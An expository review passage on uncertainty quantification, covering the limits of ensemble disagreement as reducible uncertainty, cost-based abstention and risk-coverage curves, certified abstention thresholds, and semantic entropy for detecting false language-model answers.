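Wimmer and colleagues trained image classifiers on between 1 and 100 percent of two standard data sets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs). They used either ten separately trained networks or ten samples from a Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around the weights of a single network. If the split worked, disagreement among the networks would start high and fall as the training data grew, while the estimate of irreducible uncertainty would rise toward its true value. But the irreducible estimate started high and fell in three of the four cases, and disagreement was generally low even with little data and poor accuracy. Each network's predictions were uncertain because it had been trained on few images, and the formula counted much of that uncertainty as irreducible.

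The result also depended on how the ensemble was built. When classifiers trained on rectangles were shown irregular polygons, the Laplace approximation put almost all of the added uncertainty into the reducible part, while the deep ensemble raised both parts.

Disagreement can even rise as the training set grows. *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024) reports that, among ten networks trained on subsets of CIFAR10, average disagreement increased with the number of images up to about a thousand, then began to fall as expected. With small training sets, disagreement also poorly distinguished the images that the ensemble got right from those it got wrong. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) likewise found no steady decline with more data in small networks, although a modified training loss restored it. An engineer who looked only at disagreement could therefore wrongly conclude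 that a model trained on very little data needed little more.

These failures might come from poor approximations to Bayes' rule, so *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* tests two models simple enough for exact updating. One predicts tosses of a fair coin, and the other predicts numbers drawn from a bell curve. Both would find the true distribution with unlimited data. Each model learned from 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 observations, in 50 repeated runs. With few observations, disagreement could be a poor estimate of how much the predictive entropy would eventually fall.

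A model's estimate of how much uncertainty more data would remove can be wrong even when the model follows Bayes' rule exactly. Suppose a model starts with every bias of a coin equally likely, and the first toss lands heads. The model now gives heads a probability of two thirds, so its entropy is 0.92 bits. The average entropy over the possible biases is 0.72 bits. The difference of 0.20 bits, called disagreement, is the expected long-run fall in entropy under the model's current probabilities. But if the coin is fair, unlimited tosses would raise the entropy to 1 bit, an increase of 0.08. The estimate has the wrong sign because the single toss made heads look more likely than it is.

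Disagreement nevertheless works better than total entropy for choosing which examples to label. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* compares the two in several active-learning tasks, where a model repeatedly picks an input, receives its label and updates. Choosing by disagreement gave more accurate models, even though total entropy tended to be the better estimate of the long-run fall in entropy. This suggests that disagreement is useful for some reason other than predicting that fall.

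The proposed explanation is that disagreement is a better guide to what the model will learn from the next label. In the coin example, disagreement is also the model's estimate of how much the next toss will reveal about the coin's bias. That estimate is 0.20 bits and the true average is 0.12, an error of 0.07 bits, compared with 0.28 for the long-run forecast. The same pattern appeared in the experiments, and both errors shrank as data accumulated. An active learner chooses only one label or a small batch at a time, so short-run accuracy may be enough. The paper doesn't claim that this ordering holds for every model.

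Information about the parameters can still be useless for prediction, as in the example of the retired scanner. In *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) construct a case in which a model of a smooth curve has to predict values between 0 and 1 but receives observations at points farther and farther away. As the points become more numerous and more distant, the total BALD score grows without limit, while the information gained about the values the model has to predict shrinks to zero. They also found that BALD produced less accurate models as the pool of unlabelled inputs grew, because a larger pool gave it more obscure inputs to choose.

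### When more of the same data cannot help

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026), a preprint from June, raises a problem that exact updating and unlimited data don't solve. Suppose inputs come from two regions, East and West, and all the training data come from East. Labels in East are fair coin flips. Every label in West equals a single hidden bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The model is given these rules but not the bit, and it has to predict a label in West.

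The model's prediction for West is 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing the hidden bit would remove all of this entropy, so all of it is reducible by the standard measure. A single label from West would reveal the hidden bit, but the labels from East are coin flips independent of it, so even a million of them would not reduce the entropy.

Young concludes that two common definitions of reducible uncertainty are inconsistent: the mutual information between the prediction and whatever the model doesn't know, and the uncertainty that more training data would remove. In this example, the mutual information is 1 bit, but more training data would remove none of the uncertainty. Young therefore divides uncertainty into three parts: noise, uncertainty that more of the same data would remove, and uncertainty that only data from elsewhere would remove.

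The conclusion can hold even when West's labels are noisy. If each label there matches the hidden bit only 90 percent of the time, the mutual information is 0.53 bits, the same as the disagreement for X-ray B, because the two values of the bit imply probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Data from East still remove none of these 0.53 bits, while labels from West remove them exponentially fast. By Young's bound, at most 0.009 bits remain after ten such labels.

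Real training data seldom exclude a region completely, but a rare region has almost the same effect. If one training example in 10,000 came from West, Young's bound implies that at least a quarter of the 0.53 bits would remain, on average, after 7,800 examples. Unlimited data would remove all 0.53 bits, so the strict contradiction applies only when the region is missing. That distinction may matter little to an engineer with a fixed budget.

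More data from the wrong place can even increase the supposedly reducible part. Write *J* for the hidden quantity, *Y* for the label to predict and *Z* for a new observation. All of the terms below also take the existing data as known. Young shows that the average fall in the reducible part is

$$I(J;Z)-I(J;Z\mid Y)$$

The first term measures how much the observation reveals about the hidden quantity, and the second measures how much it would still reveal to someone who already knew the label. When the first term is zero, the fall can't be positive.

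For example, suppose *J* and *Y* are independent fair bits and a sensor reports whether they are equal. Before the report, knowing *J* wouldn't help to predict *Y*, so the whole bit of uncertainty about *Y* counts as irreducible. After the report, knowing *J* would reveal *Y* exactly, so the whole bit counts as reducible, even though the total uncertainty about *Y* hasn't changed.

Young measured a similar increase in a model of smooth random curves, where a hidden bit affects how strongly the curve varies outside the training range. As the number of training points rose from 2 to 32, the mutual information rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats, increasing at every step across ten runs. It rises because the extra points sharpen the prediction for each value of the bit, so the difference between the two predictions matters more. The total entropy still falls on average, as Bayes' rule guarantees.

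Since this kind of uncertainty never falls with more of the same data, a significant fall shows that at least some of the uncertainty was reducible. Young turned this into a statistical test and ran it ten times on each of two problems. The test detected a fall in all ten runs on the problem where the training data could identify the hidden quantity, and in none of the ten runs on the problem where they could not. It requires an accurate way to calculate the mutual information, which was available because Young had designed the problems. A flat curve does not show that the uncertainty is irreducible, since learning may just be slow.

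### What an ensemble measures instead

Young's example assumes that the model can calculate the mutual information exactly. Engineers normally estimate it from how much the networks in an ensemble disagree, and Young argues that this disagreement may depend on how the networks were trained and not on how much uncertainty more data would remove. He proves this for two kinds of training.

The first kind uses many simulated problems, each with a new hidden bit. This resembles the training of systems that learn to predict from examples in their input. The best single prediction for West is 0.5, since the bit is 1 in half of the problems. With enough training, every network predicts 0.5 and the disagreement disappears. The hidden bit still accounts for 0.53 bits of uncertainty, as for X-ray B, but the ensemble's predictions now look like those for X-ray A.

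Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on this task and repeated the experiment ten times. Average disagreement fell from 0.231 nats after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000, while the true value stayed at 0.3681. Even the early disagreement came from the networks' random starting weights, so it didn't reflect knowledge about the hidden bit.

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) averages the predictions within each of several ensembles and measures the disagreement between the averages. As each ensemble grows, the averages converge and the disagreement vanishes, even without additional training data.

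Young's other case is a linear model with more parameters than training examples. Many settings of the weights then fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes the weights only in directions that affect the predictions on the training examples. In every other direction they keep their random starting values. If the prediction for a new input depends on those directions, the ensemble members will disagree by an amount set by the scale the engineer chose for the starting weights. Doubling that scale quadruples the variance of the predictions, even though the data are unchanged.

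To check this, Young trained ensembles of 256 linear models, each with 60 parameters and 20 training examples, at 11 starting scales. The measured variances differed from the formula's predictions by a median of 1.9 percent. They equalled the true Bayesian variance only where the starting scale matched the spread of plausible weights. An ensemble can still give correct Bayesian samples if its starting weights come from the right prior distribution and the training procedure preserves it.

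Young suggests that practical ensembles lie somewhere between these two cases, but his experiments use only small networks and linear models, so they don't establish how large the error is for a typical image classifier. The experiments on CIFAR10 do show that disagreement can be misleading in image classification too, at least when training data are scarce.

### Reducible by which data?

The natural reply to Young is that "reducible" never meant reducible by more of the same data, and that the uncertainty about West is reducible because some observation would remove it. Young accepts this, but points out that "reducible" then has no definite meaning until someone specifies which data the system can collect.

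Hüllermeier and Waegeman had already concluded that the split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on the setting. For example, two groups of patients may look identical on an X-ray but have different blood counts. If the model receives only X-rays, collecting more of them won't reduce the uncertainty about which group a patient belongs to. Adding blood counts makes that uncertainty reducible, although the model may need more data to learn how to use them.

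The general definition of expected uncertainty reduction avoids the contradiction because it includes a policy for collecting data. The reducible part of the uncertainty about West is 0 bits if the policy collects only from East and 1 bit if it includes West. Young complains that common practice ignores this choice. When an input produces high disagreement, engineers collect more samples from the usual source, and researchers validate a measure by showing that it declines as the training set grows. Both practices assume that the usual source contains the missing information.

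An engineer can't tell from a single number for reducible uncertainty whether to collect more data or different data. Estimating the reduction separately for each available source would answer this, but only if the model's assumptions allow for what each source might reveal. If the model assumed that labels in West were also coin flips, it would report 1 bit of irreducible noise there and no disagreement. The engineer would then see no reason to collect labels from West, even though a run of identical labels there would be strong evidence against the assumption.

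## When should a system decline to answer?

A model that has just read an X-ray must choose what to do under its present uncertainty, whether or not more data would eventually remove it. It can answer or *abstain*, which means declining to answer. If it abstains, the patient has to wait or somebody else has to read the scan. The choice depends on how the harm from that delay or extra work compares with the expected harm from answering.

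### Chow's rule

Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and abstaining costs *c*. If the model answers, it should give the label with the highest probability, *p*_max. By its own estimate it will then be wrong with probability 1 − *p*_max, which is also the expected cost of answering. Abstaining costs *c* whatever the true label is. The model should therefore answer only if

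$$1-p_{\max}\le c,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p_{\max}\ge 1-c$$

Under Chow's rule, a system should abstain when its chance of error exceeds *c*, the penalty for abstaining, where a wrong answer has a penalty of 1. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) traces classifiers that can abstain back to Chow's 1957 paper on character recognition. If *c* is 0.05, a model that gives clear lungs a probability of 0.9 should abstain, because its chance of error is 0.1, twice the penalty for abstaining. If *c* is 0.2, it should answer. With only two labels, the top probability is always at least 0.5, so a system should always answer when *c* is 0.5 or more.

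The argument also works when some errors are worse than others. The system calculates the expected loss of its best action, which is Grünwald and Dawid's measure of uncertainty, and abstains when that loss exceeds *c*. Suppose the doctor loses 10 by leaving a pneumonia untreated, 1 by treating a healthy patient, and 0.7 by abstaining. If the probability of pneumonia is *p*, treatment has an expected loss of 1 − *p* and no treatment has one of 10*p*. Both exceed 0.7 only when *p* is between 0.07 and 0.3. The doctor should therefore abstain at *p* = 0.1, where the entropy is 0.47 bits, but treat at *p* = 0.5, where the entropy is at its maximum of 1 bit. Any entropy threshold that made the doctor abstain at *p* = 0.1 would also do so at *p* = 0.5.

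### Coverage and selective risk

Often nobody can put a number on *c*. Engineers then look at every threshold at once, using labelled cases that the model did not train on. They sort the cases from the most to the least confident prediction and consider stopping after each one. *Coverage* is the share of cases the model answers, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those it answers. Ten X-rays might give:

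| X-ray | Top probability | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 10% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.97 | right | 20% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.95 | right | 30% | 0 |
| 4 | 0.92 | wrong | 40% | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.88 | right | 50% | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.81 | right | 60% | 0.17 |
| 7 | 0.74 | right | 70% | 0.14 |
| 8 | 0.66 | wrong | 80% | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.58 | right | 90% | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.52 | wrong | 100% | 0.30 |

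Under Chow's rule with *c* = 0.2, the model answers the first six questions. It makes one error and abstains four times, for a total loss of 1.8, compared with 3 for answering everything and 2 for answering nothing.

Plotting the last two columns against each other gives the *risk–coverage curve*. The area under it is the average selective risk over all coverages, here 0.153. A random order would give 0.30 on average. A perfect order would put all seven right answers first and give 0.065, so the *excess area* over a perfect order is 0.088. Confident errors account for most of the area under the curve because they count at every later coverage, and the fourth X-ray contributes 72 percent of the total area.

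Another common summary is AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random wrong answer as riskier than a random right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the table, the score orders 16 of the 21 pairs correctly, so AUROC is 0.76. If the three errors had come fifth, seventh and tenth, AUROC would still be 0.76, but the area under the risk–coverage curve would drop to 0.142. A system tuned for AUROC may therefore not have the best risk–coverage curve, as Rabanser and Papernot point out.

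### Entropy or top probability?

Many systems abstain when entropy is high rather than when the top probability is low. With two labels this makes no difference, because both scores rank cases in the same order. Under Chow's rule with *c* = 0.1, for example, a system with two labels answers when the entropy is at most 0.47 bits.

Entropy thresholds and Chow's rule can disagree once there are three labels. A prediction of (0.5, 0.5, 0) has an entropy of 1 bit, while (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) has 1.37 bits, yet the second is more likely to be right. If abstaining is penalized 0.45 times as much as an error, Chow's rule answers the second and declines the first. No entropy threshold can do this, because any threshold that accepts 1.37 bits also accepts 1 bit.

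The mismatch grows with the number of labels. With 1,000 labels, a prediction whose top probability is 0.9 can have an entropy from 0.47 to 1.47 bits, depending on how it divides the remaining 0.1 among the other labels. It can therefore have higher entropy than an even split between two labels, which has 1 bit.

Whether top probability or entropy is the better score depends on the loss. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, prove that the expected area under the curve is smallest when a system answers cases in order of expected loss, lowest first. If only errors count, as when a system names a single diagnosis, the right score is the top probability. Entropy is the right score under log loss, which suits a system that publishes probabilities for others to act on.

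They tested this with a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, that predicts the type of forest on a piece of land from map data. The areas, averaged over three runs, were as follows, with lower values better:

| Loss | Top probability | Brier uncertainty | Entropy | Ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.204 | 0.217 | 0.234 | 0.276 |
| Log loss | 0.942 | 0.915 | 0.916 | 1.047 |

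Top probability is clearly better than entropy for the error rate, since its lead is several times the variation between runs. The evidence for entropy under log loss is weaker. Entropy's lead over top probability is 0.026, about the same as the variation between runs, and the Brier measure does as well as entropy.

### Why disagreement is the wrong score

Ensemble disagreement ranked last under both losses. All ten networks gave X-ray A a 0.5 probability of pneumonia, so their disagreement is zero. A system that abstained only on high disagreement would therefore answer this case before almost any other, despite a 50 percent chance of error. If half the networks gave another image a 0.99 probability of clear lungs and half gave it 0.75, disagreement would be 0.11 bits. The system would answer this image later than X-ray A, although the chance of error is only 13 percent.

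Disagreement among the networks leaves out label noise, which causes errors just as missing knowledge does. The networks' average entropy does not reflect their disagreement, so it is 0.47 bits both for X-ray B, where half the networks gave 0.9 and half gave 0.1, and for an image on which all ten gave 0.9. Hofman and colleagues conclude that systems should decide when to abstain using total uncertainty, measured with the loss that matters for the task. They therefore question the common practice of judging measures of reducible uncertainty by how well they support abstention.

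Total uncertainty also did better than its reducible part alone in a comparison of models that predict numbers instead of labels. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) reports average selective-prediction scores over several data sets of 0.323 for total uncertainty under log loss and 0.397 for the reducible part alone, where lower is better.

### Answer, gather information or abstain

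Expected future entropy matters when the system can gather information before deciding whether to answer. Roughly, the system answers if its present entropy is low. If the entropy is high but a test should reduce it enough to justify running it, the system runs the test. If no such test is available, the system abstains.

Costs make this precise. Let a test cost *k*, with results *x*. After each result the system can still choose between answering and abstaining, so testing first has an expected cost of

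$$k+\sum_x p(x)\,\min\big\{1-\max_y p(y\mid x),\;c\big\}$$

The system compares this with 1 − *p*_max for answering now and *c* for abstaining now, and takes the cheapest option. Suppose abstaining costs 0.2 and a blood test costs 0.05. The test is right 90 percent of the time for the first two patients below, but only 55 percent of the time for the third:

| Probability of pneumonia | Present entropy, bits | Expected entropy after test, bits | Cost of answering | Cost of testing first | Cheapest option |
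|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.06 | answer |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.15 | test |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.25 | abstain |

The second and third patients have the same present entropy and need different decisions, so present entropy alone cannot settle the matter.

Entropy is only a proxy for expected loss here, and lowering it need not improve the answer. For the original patient, with a 0.1 probability of pneumonia, the 90 percent test reduces expected entropy from 0.47 to 0.26 bits. But a positive result only raises that probability to 0.5, so neither result would justify changing the answer. The chance of error stays at 0.10, and a system that must answer gains nothing from the test. The test becomes useful when the system can abstain. If abstaining carries a loss of 0.08, the system can answer after a negative result and abstain after a positive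 one, for an expected loss of 0.024, compared with 0.08 if it abstains without testing. The test is then worthwhile if its cost, in the same units, is below 0.056.

The formula also accounts for only one further test, so a system using it can abstain too early. Suppose a patient is at even odds, a wrong answer has a loss of 1, and abstaining has a loss of 0.2. The only available test is right 75 percent of the time and adds 0.02 to the loss each time it is used. After one test, the chance of error is still 25 percent, so the system would abstain anyway, for a total loss of 0.22. Two tests with independent errors agree with probability 0.625, and when they agree the chance of error falls to 10 percent. If the system runs both tests and abstains only when they disagree, its expected loss is 0.178, which is less than the loss from abstaining at once.

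Disagreement is useful for choosing between gathering information and abstaining. Hofman and colleagues define reducible uncertainty as the expected drop in loss from learning the true probabilities. If the loss counts errors, learning them would be expected to cut the chance of error from 0.5 to 0.1 for X-ray B but leave it unchanged for X-ray A, so more labelled images could help only with B. Even with zero disagreement, a system needn't abstain on X-ray A straight away, because a blood test may still settle the diagnosis.

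### Setting a threshold on held-out data

Chow's threshold of 1 − *c* is right only if the model's probabilities are accurate. Engineers therefore often set a target for selective risk and find a threshold that meets it on labelled cases held out from training. This method uses the score only to rank cases. With a target of 15 percent, the system could answer seven of the ten X-rays in the table, with one error.

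Seven cases are far too few to make that figure reliable. A system with a true error rate of 52 percent would still make at most one error in seven cases about 5 percent of the time. Trying many thresholds adds to the problem, because the one that looks best may have done well by chance.

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, a paper from July, replace the observed error rate with an upper confidence bound. If the system answers *n* held-out cases at some threshold and gets a share *R̂* of them wrong, their simpler version uses Hoeffding's inequality:

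$$B=\hat R+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\gamma)}{2n}}$$

The true error rate exceeds the bound *B* with probability at most *γ*. The other version, the Clopper–Pearson bound, uses the exact binomial distribution and is often tighter. The method picks the threshold with the highest coverage among those whose bound is at or below the target. If none qualifies, it returns no threshold.

Because the threshold is chosen from *K* candidates, the permitted failure probability *δ* is divided equally among their bounds, so *γ* = *δ*/*K* for each. Suppose there are 20 candidate thresholds, *δ* is 0.05, and one threshold yields 30 errors in 500 answers, or 6 percent. The Hoeffding bound on its error rate is 13.7 percent, and the Clopper–Pearson bound is 9.6 percent. Only the Clopper–Pearson bound would certify this threshold for a target of 10 percent.

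The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the method either returns no threshold or returns one whose true selective risk meets the target. The proof is short. Each bound fails with probability at most *δ*/*K*, so the chance that any of them fails is at most *δ*, and if none fails, every certified threshold is safe. The score itself can be a crude one, since a poor score only lowers coverage. But the theorem requires two things:

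- The held-out cases and the future cases must be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source in no particular order. The proof in fact assumes independent draws from one distribution. A change in the data after deployment voids the guarantee.
- Engineers must fix the list of candidate thresholds before they see which held-out answers are wrong.

The published algorithm doesn't meet the second requirement. It tries every score that occurs in the held-out data and uses the full *δ* for each. Dong and Shinnou justify this as fixed-sequence testing, which checks thresholds in a set order and stops at the first failure. But their algorithm continues after a failure and keeps the last threshold that passes, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover their experiments.

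The experiments used seven small open language models on multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA and open-ended ones from TriviaQA. The score was semantic entropy, the entropy over the meanings of several sampled answers. Each result is an average over 100 random splits of the questions into a half for setting the threshold and a half for testing. With a target of 10 percent and the Clopper–Pearson bound, the average error rate among answered questions was between 7.1 and 9.2 percent for every model on both sets. Coverage varied far more, as four of the models show on CommonsenseQA:

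| Model | Error rate if it answers everything | Error rate among answered | Coverage | Splits with no threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 9.2% | 87% | 0 of 100 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 9.0% | 61% | 0 of 100 |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 7.1% | 13% | 0 of 100 |
| Vicuna-7B | 41.0% | 8.0% | not reported | 66 of 100 |

These averages are encouraging, but the theorem limits how often the error rate exceeds the target, and the tables don't include that frequency. Qwen2.5-14B's error rate averaged 9.2 percent across splits, with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points, so it probably exceeded 10 percent on some of them. Part of the variation between splits comes from the limited number of test questions.

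When the target was 5 percent, two average error rates exceeded it. Vicuna-13B averaged 5.5 percent on CommonsenseQA, where 86 of 100 splits gave no threshold, and Vicuna-7B averaged 5.7 percent on TriviaQA, where 99 gave none. These results are compatible with the guarantee, which limits how often the method returns a bad threshold but doesn't ensure that most of the thresholds it returns are good. An engineer who obtains a threshold only after many failed attempts should therefore distrust it.

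### The gap between real and perfect abstention

Even a well-chosen threshold can't repair a score that puts cases in the wrong order. Rabanser and Papernot study the gap between a model's accuracy at each coverage and the accuracy that a perfect order would achieve. Summed over all coverages, the gap is the excess area from the ten X-rays. They attribute it to five sources:

- *Bayes noise*: the input doesn't determine the label, so even the best possible classifier makes errors
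- *approximation error*: the model is too limited to match the best possible classifier
- *ranking error*: the score puts cases that the model is likely to get wrong ahead of ones it is likely to get right
- *statistical noise*: the data for setting and testing the threshold are finite
- a remainder, mainly from imperfect training and distribution shift

The experiments change one factor at a time and measure the whole excess area, not the size of each source separately. For Gemma 3 4B, an open language model, the area was 0.107 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. It was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter, judged by how well people and language models agreed on them. The larger Gemma 3 12B had an area of 0.082 on the full exam. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the areas were 0.114 for the smaller model and 0.091 for the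 larger.

The larger model seems to do better because it makes fewer errors, not because it recognises them better. If a model has accuracy *a* and answers in random order, the expected excess area is −*a* ln *a*. On MMLU this is 0.308 for the smaller model, which is 59.6 percent accurate, and 0.219 for the larger, at 74.5 percent. The actual areas are 35 and 37 percent of these values. On ARC-Challenge the figure is 35 percent for both models. The expected area for random order never exceeds 0.368, so the area of 0.316 for the noisiest quarter is at least 86 percent of it, which means the model's confidence was little or no help on those questions.

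The five terms form an upper bound on the gap, so they can't show what percentage of it is due to ranking. The printed formula for approximation error is also faulty, since it can give the maximum value of 1 to a model that is certain and right. If the term means the extra error compared with the best possible classifier, as the text suggests, then noise and approximation error add up to the whole selective risk. The gap can never be larger than that, so the bound holds without the ranking term. The list is still useful for diagnosing a gap.

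Regardless of the bound, adjusting confidence scores to better match observed accuracy leaves the risk–coverage curve unchanged if the cases stay in the same order. The most common adjustment, temperature scaling, divides a model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. With three or more labels, it can swap the order of two cases, though this is rare. In one of Rabanser and Papernot's examples, the top probabilities of two inputs change from 0.576 and 0.512 to 0.411 and 0.428. In their tests on small photographs, temperature scaling improved calibration but barely changed the gap. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because the average can put the cases in a different order.

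## How well does entropy flag false answers from language models?

A system that abstains needs a score that separates likely errors from likely successes. A classifier with ten labels has only ten probabilities, so its entropy is easy to calculate. A language model has a vast number of possible answers to a question, and many of them mean the same thing. The entropy over those answers therefore depends on wording as well as meaning. *Semantic entropy*, the score in Dong and Shinnou's experiments, ignores differences in wording.

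### One answer, many wordings

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the token probabilities. If a model always names Paris as the capital of France but is equally likely to use any of eight phrasings, the entropy over its sentences is 3 bits. If the same model is asked which protein a drug acts on and names one of two proteins with equal probability, always in the same phrasing, the entropy is 1 bit. A system that abstained at high entropy would decline the question about France first, although the model always gives the same answer to it.

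The two sources of variation add up exactly. Write *S* for the sentence and *C* for its meaning. Because the sentence determines the meaning,

$$H(S)=H(C)+H(S\mid C)$$

*H*(*C*) is the semantic entropy, and *H*(*S* | *C*) is the average entropy of the wording once the meaning is fixed. The question about France has 0 bits of semantic entropy and 3 bits from wording, while the question about the drug has 1 bit and 0 bits, respectively.

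Entropy over sentences also tends to grow with the length of the answer, because every extra token multiplies the answer's probability by a number below one. Engineers often correct for this by dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) notes that this correction has had some success in practice but little theoretical justification. The correction also doesn't address the variation in wording.

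### From ten answers to one number

Farquhar and colleagues calculate semantic entropy in three steps:

1. *Sample.* The model answers the same question ten times, with nothing changed except the random seed. The sampling follows the model's own token probabilities, apart from cutting off the least likely tokens.
2. *Group.* Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question. Another language model judges the entailment. Each new answer is compared with one member of every existing group and starts its own group if it matches none of them.
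3. *Take the entropy.* The probability of a group is the sum of the probabilities of its answers, rescaled so that all the groups add up to one. A discrete version uses the share of answers in each group instead, so it works even when a company reveals only the model's text.

Two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other, because a vague answer often follows from a precise one. "It blocks KRAS G12C" entails "It blocks a form of KRAS", but the second does not entail the first, so they go into separate groups.

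If ten answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1, the discrete version gives 0.7 × 0.51 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.1 × 3.32, or 1.16 bits. If all ten agree, they form one group and the entropy is 0 bits. If every answer has a different meaning, the entropy is at its maximum of 3.32 bits. Counting exact wordings would give 3.32 bits in all three cases if no two answers used the same words.

The estimate can be 0 bits even if the model sometimes gives a different answer. If it did so 10 percent of the time, its real semantic entropy would be 0.47 bits, but ten samples would still all agree 35 percent of the time.

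The grouping can also go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave the full date, 1 October 1998, and others gave only the year. The method put these in separate groups and so flagged a correct answer as unreliable. Whether the full date and the year count as the same answer depends on what the person asking needs.

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary under the current prompt. To estimate the entropy expected after a web search or a clarifying question, a system would have to sample a new set of answers for each possible result. With ten possible results and ten answers per set, this takes 100 answers instead of ten. Semantic entropy also doesn't separate reducible from irreducible uncertainty, because all the samples come from a single model.

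### The first large test

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced the measure in *Semantic uncertainty* (2023). A larger test, published in *Nature* a year later, made it widely known. The test covered six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models answered 400 test questions from each of five sets: trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google queries and elementary mathematics. Some sets come with background passages, which the researchers removed because the models made too few errors to study when they had them.

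For each question, the researchers judged one further answer, sampled at a low temperature so that it was close to the model's most likely response. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, the results were:

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy over wordings, corrected for length | 0.691 |
| Classifier that reads the model's internal activations | 0.687 |

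P(True) is the probability a model assigns to "true" when it is shown its own sampled answers and asked whether the main one is true. The classifier learns from questions with known answers, and it did worse when the test questions came from a different set. Semantic entropy needs no labelled examples, and its average AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. At an AUROC of 0.79, a right answer still gets higher entropy than a wrong one in about one in five pairs. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so semantic entropy's lead might shrink for more capable models.

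Longer texts need an extra step, because a model that writes a biography twice may cover family in one version and career in the other. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the researchers calculated the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true or using a version of P(True) adapted to long texts. After the system rejected the riskiest 20 percent of claims, however, P(True) gave slightly higher accuracy on the rest.

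### Cheaper scores and stricter targets

Semantic entropy takes a lot of computation because each question requires ten extra answers and up to 90 entailment checks if no two answers agree. In 2024, Jannik Kossen, who co-wrote the *Nature* paper, and colleagues proposed a method that needs less computation, the *semantic entropy probe*. As a language model processes a question, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. The probe is a simple classifier that uses these activations to predict whether semantic entropy would be high or low. Engineers still have to sample answers to train the probe, but afterward it can give a score before the model starts its answer.

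A *correctness probe* works the same way but is trained on labels that record whether the model's answer was right. Unlike the entropy probe, it therefore needs an answer key.

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, a paper from March, compared these scores on four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA, from the biomedical set BioASQ, and from MedicalQA, which consists of medical exam questions without their multiple-choice options. Each set had 1,000 questions, of which 700 were for training, 150 for choosing a threshold and 150 for testing. The last column combines sampled semantic entropy with the correctness probe:

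| Model | Question set | Accuracy | Semantic entropy | Entropy probe | Correctness probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | TriviaQA | 64% | 0.884 | 0.723 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| | BioASQ | 48% | 0.737 | 0.697 | 0.669 | 0.702 |
| | MedicalQA | 22% | 0.688 | 0.626 | 0.642 | 0.666 |
| Qwen3 4B | TriviaQA | 52% | 0.844 | 0.779 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| | BioASQ | 40% | 0.717 | 0.622 | 0.709 | 0.722 |
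| | MedicalQA | 23% | 0.648 | 0.643 | 0.671 | 0.681 |
| Gemma 3 4B | TriviaQA | 56% | 0.752 | 0.748 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| | BioASQ | 36% | 0.777 | 0.776 | 0.746 | 0.761 |
| | MedicalQA | 17% | 0.701 | 0.634 | 0.755 | 0.789 |
| Ministral 8B | TriviaQA | 72% | 0.823 | 0.729 | 0.750 | 0.796 |
| | BioASQ | 50% | 0.811 | 0.798 | 0.759 | 0.791 |
| | MedicalQA | 23% | 0.772 | 0.539 | 0.569 | 0.628 |

Among the single scores, sampled semantic entropy had the highest average on every question set: 0.826 on TriviaQA, 0.760 on BioASQ and 0.702 on MedicalQA. The entropy probe, which avoids the sampling, was somewhat less accurate, averaging 0.745, 0.723 and 0.610 on the same sets. With 150 test questions, each value has a standard error of roughly 0.02 to 0.06, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

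In Phillips and colleagues' results, adding the correctness probe to sampled semantic entropy raised AUROC in five of the twelve cases and lowered it in seven, most sharply for Ministral on MedicalQA. This contradicts their claim that the combination consistently improved AUROC over entropy alone. The combination did lower the excess area under the risk–coverage curve, which is an improvement, in seven cases. The evidence for combining is stronger with the entropy probe, which takes less compute; adding the correctness probe to it raised AUROC in nine of the twelve cases.

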